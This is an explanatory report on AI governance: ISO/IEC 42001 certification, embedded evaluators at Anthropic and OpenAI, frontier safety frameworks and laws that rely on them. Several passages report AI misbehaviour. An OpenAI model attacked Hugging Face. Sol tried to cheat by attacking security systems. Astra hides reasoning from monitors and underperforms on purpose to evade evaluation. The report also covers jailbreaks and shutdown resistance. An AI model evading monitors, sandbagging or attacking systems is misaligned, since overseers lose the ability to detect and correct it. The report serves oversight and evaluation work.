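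Auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a major or minor nonconformity. A company that has never done an internal audit would probably get a major one, because that failure casts doubt on the whole management system. A single late update to an impact assessment would probably be minor. The company must correct any major nonconformity before it can be certified, but for a minor one it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting it.

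A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and does a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings, according to Patil in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. Auditors work from samples, so this result doesn't mean that every team followed every procedure.

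### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

An unqualified firm can sell certificates, so careful buyers look for accreditation, in which a recognised body checks that a certifier is competent and impartial. According to the think tank CEPA, the UK Accreditation Service accredited the first certifier under its ISO/IEC 42001 scheme, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026.

All certifiers of management systems work under a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. According to *ISO/IEC 42001*, an online guide to the standard of the same name, these requirements cover auditors' competence, the calculation of audit time, and certification documents.

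Each of these requirements addresses a weakness. An auditor trained in information security may know how to check access logs but not how to judge whether a team chose a sensible test for bias. Certifiers compete on price, and the easiest way to make an audit cheaper is to shorten it, so a common method for calculating audit time limits how much they can shorten it. Clear certification documents help a buyer see what the auditor covered. But ISO/IEC 42006 is about audits of management systems, and an auditor can meet it without testing any model.

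The standard appeared in mid-2025, after AWS, Google and Anthropic had obtained their certificates, so their auditors worked without the final AI-specific rules. The recertification audits, due from late 2027, should be a better test.

### Which developers hold a certificate

The table lists what the companies themselves have published. As in the earlier comparison of company frameworks, "not found" means only that the material compared here does not include that detail.

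| Company | Date | Certifier | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | November 2024 | Not found | Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe |
| Google | December 2024 for Google Cloud | Not found | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Schellman, accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board | "Our AI management system", with no list of products |
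| Microsoft | By March 2025 | Mastermind, accredited by the International Accreditation Service | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
| Microsoft | Not found | Mastermind, with the same accreditation | Azure AI Foundry Models, including Azure OpenAI models, and Security Copilot |
| IBM | Not found | Not found | OpenShift AI, from IBM's subsidiary Red Hat |
| OpenAI | Not found | Not found | Not found |

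CEPA says all six companies hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but OpenAI's own material does not support this. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists its products against ISO/IEC 27001 for security, ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy and SOC 2, an American type of audit report, but not against ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may have obtained a certificate since then, or CEPA may be mistaken.

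CEPA's list of companies doesn't include Meta or xAI, which develops the Grok models. This is weak evidence that they have no certificate, because CEPA doesn't present the list as complete.

Differences in the certificates' scopes matter to buyers. Amazon Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers. A certificate for Bedrock is evidence about how Amazon runs the service, and doesn't cover another developer's choice of training data. Similarly, Microsoft includes the Azure OpenAI models in its scope, but OpenAI trained those models, so customers can't learn from Microsoft's certificate how OpenAI tested them during training.

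Anthropic's certificate probably comes closer to covering model development. In announcing it, Anthropic (2025) referred to policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems, and to testing and monitoring. But the phrase "our AI management system" doesn't identify which models, teams or training stages Schellman examined. Anthropic provides the certificate through its online Trust Center, and a buyer should read the scope there before relying on the announcement. Google's certificate is in a public register, and Microsoft offers both its certificates and its audit reports through a portal.

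A supplier's certificate also does not extend to its customers. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* tells businesses that they can use the Copilot certificate in their own compliance assessment but must hire an assessor to examine their own controls and how they have set up Copilot. An employer that bought the applicant-ranking tool would be in the same position.

### What a certificate shows

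A certificate is reasonable evidence that a company had a working process for managing AI risks within the stated scope at the time of the audit. It does not show that a model is safe or that the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, CEPA says a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate, that Claude resists misuse or that Gemini is free from bias.

One reason for this is that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page. That is broadly right, since each company chooses its own controls. An auditor can object to a missing assessment or a weak reason for leaving out a control, but it is much harder to object to a company's tolerance for risk.

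In the earlier test of the ranking tool, 7% of the men and 3% of the women reached the top 20, a gap of four percentage points. If the company had set its maximum gap at two points and sold the tool anyway, without recording a decision to make an exception, an auditor who sampled the tool would have a clear nonconformity to report. If the company had set the maximum at five points, the same tool would pass, because the standard sets no limit of its own.

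Certification is still useful because many failures are more basic than this. Teams forget to update assessments, leave approvals blank, or plan tests that nobody runs. An auditor with access to the records has a good chance of finding these lapses, which outsiders can seldom detect from a published policy.

### NIST and Google's "mature" rating

No official certificate exists for the NIST AI RMF, mainly because it is flexible guidance with no pass mark. Auditors would have to decide for themselves which outcomes were required and how much evidence was enough, and they could reasonably disagree. A company can still hire a firm to compare its practices with the framework, as Google did.

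In late 2023, the cybersecurity firm Coalfire assessed Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building AI applications. Pote, Shurbutt and colleagues explain in *Coalfire Partners with Google Cloud to Assess AI Governance and Security Risks* (2024) that the firm turned NIST's 72 subcategories into 72 assessment objectives and considered how Google tested and checked its AI under each. For ISO/IEC 42001, Coalfire did a readiness assessment and interviewed staff about the clauses and the Annex A controls. Google later reported that "Google Cloud AI" was rated "mature" for its readiness under both the NIST and ISO/IEC documents.

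NIST has no maturity scale for the AI RMF, so "mature" is Coalfire's judgement. Neither company's public account defines the term, gives results for the 72 objectives or lists the gaps Coalfire found. The phrase "Google Cloud AI" also sounds broader than the one platform Coalfire says it assessed.

Coalfire's published findings are favourable and fairly general. Google had added an analysis of AI harms to its existing risk assessment, and it used automated tests, human reviewers and red teaming to look for inaccurate or unfair output. These are useful practices, and Coalfire saw more of them than a customer could. However, Google chose Coalfire, which also sells advice on AI governance. In *Coalfire evaluates Google Cloud AI*, Manfra and Godfrey quote a Coalfire assessor who says Google's AI principles go back more than a decade, although Google adopted them in 2018. This error proves little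 about the assessment, but the promotional post that contains it is a large part of what the public can see.

Readers can reasonably take the rating to mean that an experienced outside firm compared Google's processes with the two texts and found them well developed for the time. The rating was not a certificate, and Google obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certification separately, as Manfra announced in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (2024).

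### METR's work inside Anthropic

Evaluators test more directly whether a model is dangerous. Until recently, companies often gave them only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three problems with this arrangement. Some severe risks may arise while the company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and its response to warning signs, which tests of the model alone cannot reveal. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

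Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The problem arose so early in development that tests of the final model could not have caught it. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in making it because it is seeking this kind of access.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

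METR had by then been working at the company for two months on a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

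Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can remove non-public information from them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, as they do with an ISO certificate.

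METR judges Anthropic's decisions as well as its models. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and did not think the section on automated AI research adequately supported its conclusion. Among other criticisms, it said Anthropic had cited a survey on model use whose sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence of the overall level of risk.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could confirm that Anthropic had a procedure for checking its thresholds and had followed it. But a certification audit doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the company reached the right answer,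 which takes expertise in the models and a willingness to contradict the client.

### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI chose a more limited arrangement with more organisations. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first "embedded assessors".

A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the alignment or control measures that apply to them or their successors. The team will examine training, safety tests and internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in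 how its work is scored.

METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks like contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's research may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is the least like an independent check.

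Transluce's access to OpenAI falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can examine a few models, selected tests, transcripts of earlier runs and safety documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends.

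Evaluators also have limited contact with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

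These restrictions also affect what the assessors can publish. Apollo cannot report something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, with similar provisions for redaction, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because the main reason to work inside a company is to examine what outsiders cannot. Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

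### Payment and independence

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The management system within a stated scope | AI's effect on the pace of research, and the company's risk reports | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Access | Documents, records and interviews | Employee-like access to internal tools and systems | Selected models, tests, transcripts and documents |
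| Payment | The company pays | None, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | None, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Publication | Usually only the certificate and its scope | Public reports, subject to redaction | A public report on released models only, subject to redaction |
| Formal power | Can refuse or withdraw the certificate | None over Anthropic's decisions | None over OpenAI's decisions |

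METR's finances do not depend on Anthropic's fees. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Accenture's arrangement is closer to a certifier's, because Anthropic is paying the consultancy to evaluate its models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest $1 billion or more in the field over five years. As Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. That position is reasonable, but until such funding exists, Accenture has a financial interest in keeping Anthropic as a large client.

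An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still be too close to it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time.

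METR's public criticism of two Anthropic risk reports suggests that friendly relations with the company have not silenced it. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing an unfavorable report or announcing that it has lost access, but it cannot make the company change a decision.

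Evaluators also lack an agreed standard to apply. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not yet make standardised claims about safety and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Redactions therefore matter more here than in an ISO audit. Most people will accept an ISO auditor's report of a missing internal audit without seeing the file, but when METR estimates how fast a company's research is accelerating, other experts need the evidence to judge whether the method was any good.

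Some common rules for outside evaluators are starting to appear. Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Like ISO/IEC 42006, AEF-1 covers how outsiders do their work, so two evaluators could both follow it and still disagree about whether a model is safe to release.

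## Frontier safety frameworks and the standards they cite

An outside evaluator needs a risk limit to judge whether a model is safe to release, and NIST and ISO/IEC leave each company to set its own. For the most severe risks, leading developers have tried to do so in a separate document called a frontier safety framework.

A separate document makes sense because reviews that start from a product's intended use can miss a dangerous ability. The bar for harm is also much higher. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can be measured and could plausibly cause harm on that scale. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause with older tools, and it must be immediate or irreparable. A biased hiring tool would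 fail most of these tests, even if it wronged many applicants.

Under a frontier safety policy, a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* calls this method "responsible capability scaling". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 companies, not including IBM, had published one by December 2025.

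### From a dangerous capability to a decision

OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). For each kind, staff write a threat model (how the capability could lead to severe harm) and set two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

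Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores set beforehand. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker may get past refusals, and give it the best available tools. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower limit on what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

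If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list how the harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. They consider harm caused by malicious users separately from harm that a misaligned model causes on its own. At the High threshold, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, it also needs them during development, and must halt development until it has specified what standard would be sufficient. The advisory group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

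OpenAI states in advance which finding would make it stop, which Microsoft's 2022 Standard mostly does not do. But OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without setting a numerical standard.

### The Critical cybersecurity threshold and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in 2026. A model reaches this threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given a general instruction.

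In August, OpenAI announced that preliminary tests could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, staff built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

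Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but the published examples cover only a few, so OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious reading.

OpenAI then trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests more reliably as a safeguard against malicious users. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added automated filters to back up the refusals and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

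To test for misaligned behaviour, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also set up monitoring that can automatically stop Astra when it appears to exceed its permissions.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened these protections, then concluded that they were sufficient and released the model on 3 September. *Path to Astra* describes in general terms what the safeguards had to achieve but gives no minimum score for any of them, so an outsider cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would have postponed the launch.

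The framework was also out of date. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached a Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that the rewrite was still in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 wording.

At launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. OpenAI notes that these tests were mostly adversarial and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

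A clean test record is weaker evidence when a model is better at hiding its reasoning. OpenAI's framework anticipates this problem by recommending cautious assumptions about models that underperform on purpose, and safeguards that still work if a model tries to undermine them. However, its High and Critical thresholds concern what a model can do to the outside world, not how well people can monitor it.

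### How seven developers' frameworks compare

METR looked for nine elements in each of the 12 policies: capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that bring out a model's full abilities, a timetable for testing, accountability, and a process for updating the policy. The table covers the seven largest developers that had published a policy by then.

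| Developer and version | Severe risks covered | Elements METR did not find |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber operations; autonomous AI research | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | None |
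| Meta | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity | None |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI research | None |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; cyber operations; automated AI research | Conditions for halting development |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Conditions for halting development; tests of full abilities; timetable for testing |

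At least two of these rows are out of date or soon will be. Anthropic has moved to version 3.0 of its framework, which has weaker commitments to pause, and OpenAI is rewriting its own.

All seven developers cover biological and cyber risks, and five also cover AI that speeds up AI research. Meta's list is the shortest. A model that could automate the company's research but could not help with an attack would not trigger Meta's framework.

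METR recorded whether each element was present, so a full set doesn't mean that a framework is strict. Differences in the wording of the biological thresholds could change a decision. A model that could help a science graduate make a known biological weapon but not use it would reach OpenAI's High threshold, which covers helping people with basic training to "create" known threats. It might not reach Anthropic's first threshold in version 2.2, which covers people who create or obtain such a weapon "and deploy" it. Microsoft's High level similarly refers to developing and delivering a known threat.

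The developers also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considers the additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, which could exclude a model whose help attackers can already get elsewhere. A fixed baseline keeps the standard from weakening as dangerous tools spread, while Meta's approach focuses on the difference one more model would make. Both are defensible, but "below the threshold" would mean something different at each company.

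xAI relies more on numerical benchmarks than most of the others, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because the science is still young. Outsiders can check a number more easily, but a model can pass or fail a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with real attacks. OpenAI's combination of preset scores and expert judgement is probably the most sensible of these approaches, provided that the company explains its judgement each time.

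### Reviews before internal use and release

The gaps in the Amazon and xAI frameworks matter because a model can cause harm before anyone releases it. OpenAI had no plans to release the model chiefly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI's 2025 framework could cover models at that stage, but most of its procedure leads up to deployment.

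On 18 November, the company published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next. As 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI changes what it relies on as the model moves through them:

- During research, it trains and tests the model without internet access. OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone at this stage, so isolation and monitoring are the main protections.
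- During internal deployment, employees use the model for real work. The model can now reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI first tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it.
- For external deployment, OpenAI adds more safety tests, outside testing of its most capable models, and investigations of suspicious accounts after release.

If the evidence falls short at any point, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the advisory group settles disagreements about disclosure. These rules address the right problem, although the reviewers work for the company whose model they review.

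OpenAI also wants reviewers to see a different kind of evidence. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risk that aviation and nuclear power already use.

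A safety case is more demanding than a file of test results because its writers must explain why the results support their conclusion. For Astra, they would have to explain why a model that never cheated in a simulation would also behave well in real use, even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and critics could then challenge that explanation. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in older industries. In September it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

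### The standards OpenAI cites under California law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. OpenAI (2026) published its own on 28 May. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It cites several outside documents:

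| Document | Where OpenAI uses it | Does it govern a specific step? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF | Introduction | No, they only "inform" the general approach |
| METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies, and industry best practice | Introduction | No |
| ISO/IEC 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701 | Security and privacy programme | Yes, OpenAI aligns the programme with them and uses ISO/IEC 27001 certification to check its security controls |
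| SOC 2 Type II | The same programme | Yes, through audits of security controls |
| EU code of practice | Reports on models | Yes, it helps determine when OpenAI can skip an update |

OpenAI may also take advice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, when it identifies risks, but it doesn't name any specific Forum report or standard.

Of the standards OpenAI's document cites, the two about AI, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF, have the smallest role. Deleting the sentence that mentions them would not change any test, threshold or release decision in the document. The ISO/IEC standards with a definite role concern protecting information, including the model's weights. This fits OpenAI's July list of compliance certificates, which included ISO/IEC 27001 but not ISO/IEC 42001.

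Writing for regulators led OpenAI to cover more risks than it had in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer framework also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The coverage is thin in places, as OpenAI sets no risk tiers for manipulation and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

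Of OpenAI's two frameworks, only the *Preparedness Framework* explicitly instructs the company to halt development at the Critical level. The closest rule in the *Frontier Governance Framework* is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless added safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable, but the document doesn't specify what happens to development when it is not. OpenAI has designated this document as its framework under California law, not the *Preparedness Framework*, which has the firmer commitment to stop.

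### Matching the steps to the NIST and ISO/IEC texts

Each step in a frontier safety framework has a rough counterpart in both outside texts. The closest ones are:

| Step | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | What the frontier framework adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a dangerous capability | Map 1.1, 5.1 | Clauses 6.1.2, 6.1.4 | Names the capability and describes a route to severe harm |
| Set a threshold | Map 1.5 | Clause 6.1.1 | States what the model would have to be able to do |
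| Test the model | Measure 2.6, 2.7 | A.6.2.4 | Tests for full ability, with few refusals |
| Apply safeguards | Manage 1.3 | Clauses 6.1.3, 8.3 | Ties safeguards to each threshold |
| Decide whether to continue | Manage 1.1 | A.6.2.5 | States a condition for stopping |

A company could complete everything in the two middle columns without naming any dangerous capability. NIST comes closest to a stopping rule in Part 1 of its framework, which advises organisations to stop development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks. But it doesn't explain how to tell when such risks are present. The Generative AI Profile includes weapons and cyberattacks among its twelve risks, but it doesn't specify how much assistance from a model would be too much.

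An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could check Astra's paperwork, but nothing in the standard would help them decide whether the model's 8.5% jailbreak success rate is acceptable.

The EU's code of practice is closer to the frontier frameworks. METR quotes the code's requirement that companies define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's May document has the same wording as the Critical threshold, which Astra had reached by September. To meet the code's requirement, OpenAI therefore needs a higher tier, and has to work out what could be worse than a model that can already break into many well-protected systems.

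### What frontier frameworks could borrow from ordinary risk management

The comparison also reveals weaknesses in the company documents. NIST defines risk by both likelihood and consequences, but a capability threshold describes only what a model can do. The same model poses a much greater risk when millions of people can use it than when 20 vetted researchers can. OpenAI does estimate the probability and severity of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it doesn't publish a maximum probability it would accept. Readers therefore cannot compare a model's estimate with the limit or see whether the limit has changed.

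OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, and one careful company can do little about a danger that a rival has already released. Still, engineers in other fields do not usually get to lower their safety standards because someone else's are lower.

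Independent checking is another weakness. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits whether or not managers think they need them. OpenAI has legal and compliance reviews and reassesses its *Frontier Governance Framework* at least once a year. But under the *Preparedness Framework*, it uses outside testers only when it decides that a deployment warrants them and they are available. A developer is most likely to skip outside testing when it is confident in its own results, which is also when that testing could be most valuable.

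Frontier frameworks can also miss risks that nobody knows how to test for. NIST asks organisations to document the risks they cannot measure, while OpenAI closely tracks only risks that it can measure. OpenAI partly makes up for this with a second list of research topics, including models that copy themselves or resist shutdown. Those topics have no High or Critical thresholds, so a worrying result would lead to further discussion or extra safeguards but would not automatically trigger a halt.

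Developers could fix some of these problems together. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer acknowledged in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and proposed shared industry standards, starting with the monitoring of models (Lehane, 2026). Lehane wants these standards to complement mandatory rules. Monitoring is a reasonable place to start because it can catch harm at every stage, including before release. But to be useful in a case like Astra's, a shared standard would also have to specify when a model has become so hard to monitor that its developer must stop.

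## How laws use voluntary frameworks and standards

California requires large AI developers to explain how they use national and international standards, which is probably one reason OpenAI's framework for the state mentions ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF. A company that ignores voluntary documents like these, or misstates how it follows them, can sometimes lose a legal protection or pay a fine.

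Six statutory provisions, one of them now repealed, show how this works:

| Law | Voluntary document | When it matters | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 40 | Harmonised standard | A provider follows a standard that the Commission has cited | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
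| EU AI Act, Article 56 | Code of practice | A provider of a general-purpose model uses the code to show compliance | The Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The company's own framework | A large developer builds a frontier model | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The company's own framework | A large developer builds a frontier model | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
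| Texas's AI law | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework | A company finds its own violation through an internal review | State attorney general | $200,000 per violation, or more if it continues |
| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | A company found and fixed its own violation | State attorney general | $20,000 per violation |

### Presumption of conformity in the EU

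The EU AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't define one. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, supply the technical detail. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to one of these standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities.

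The applicant-ranking tool, for example, could benefit. The Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, but lets the provider do its own assessment before selling it. If a national authority later investigates, a provider that followed a cited standard starts in a strong position, while one that used its own method has to show that the method was good enough.

A standard gains this legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Experts on JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, draft the text. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not help with the drafting. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act. Each cited standard has an annex that maps its clauses to the legal requirements. The annex is a kind of crosswalk, but the Commission checks it against both the standard and the Act,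 which NIST does not do for crosswalks.

By late October 2026, the European Commission had cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's July publication. The Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

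EN 18286 addresses Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have written procedures for design, testing, risk management, incident reporting and other tasks. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) reports that the remaining standards, on subjects such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy, were still in development in October. A company could therefore follow EN 18286 completely and still have no presumption that its hiring tool is accurate or that its training data were suitable.

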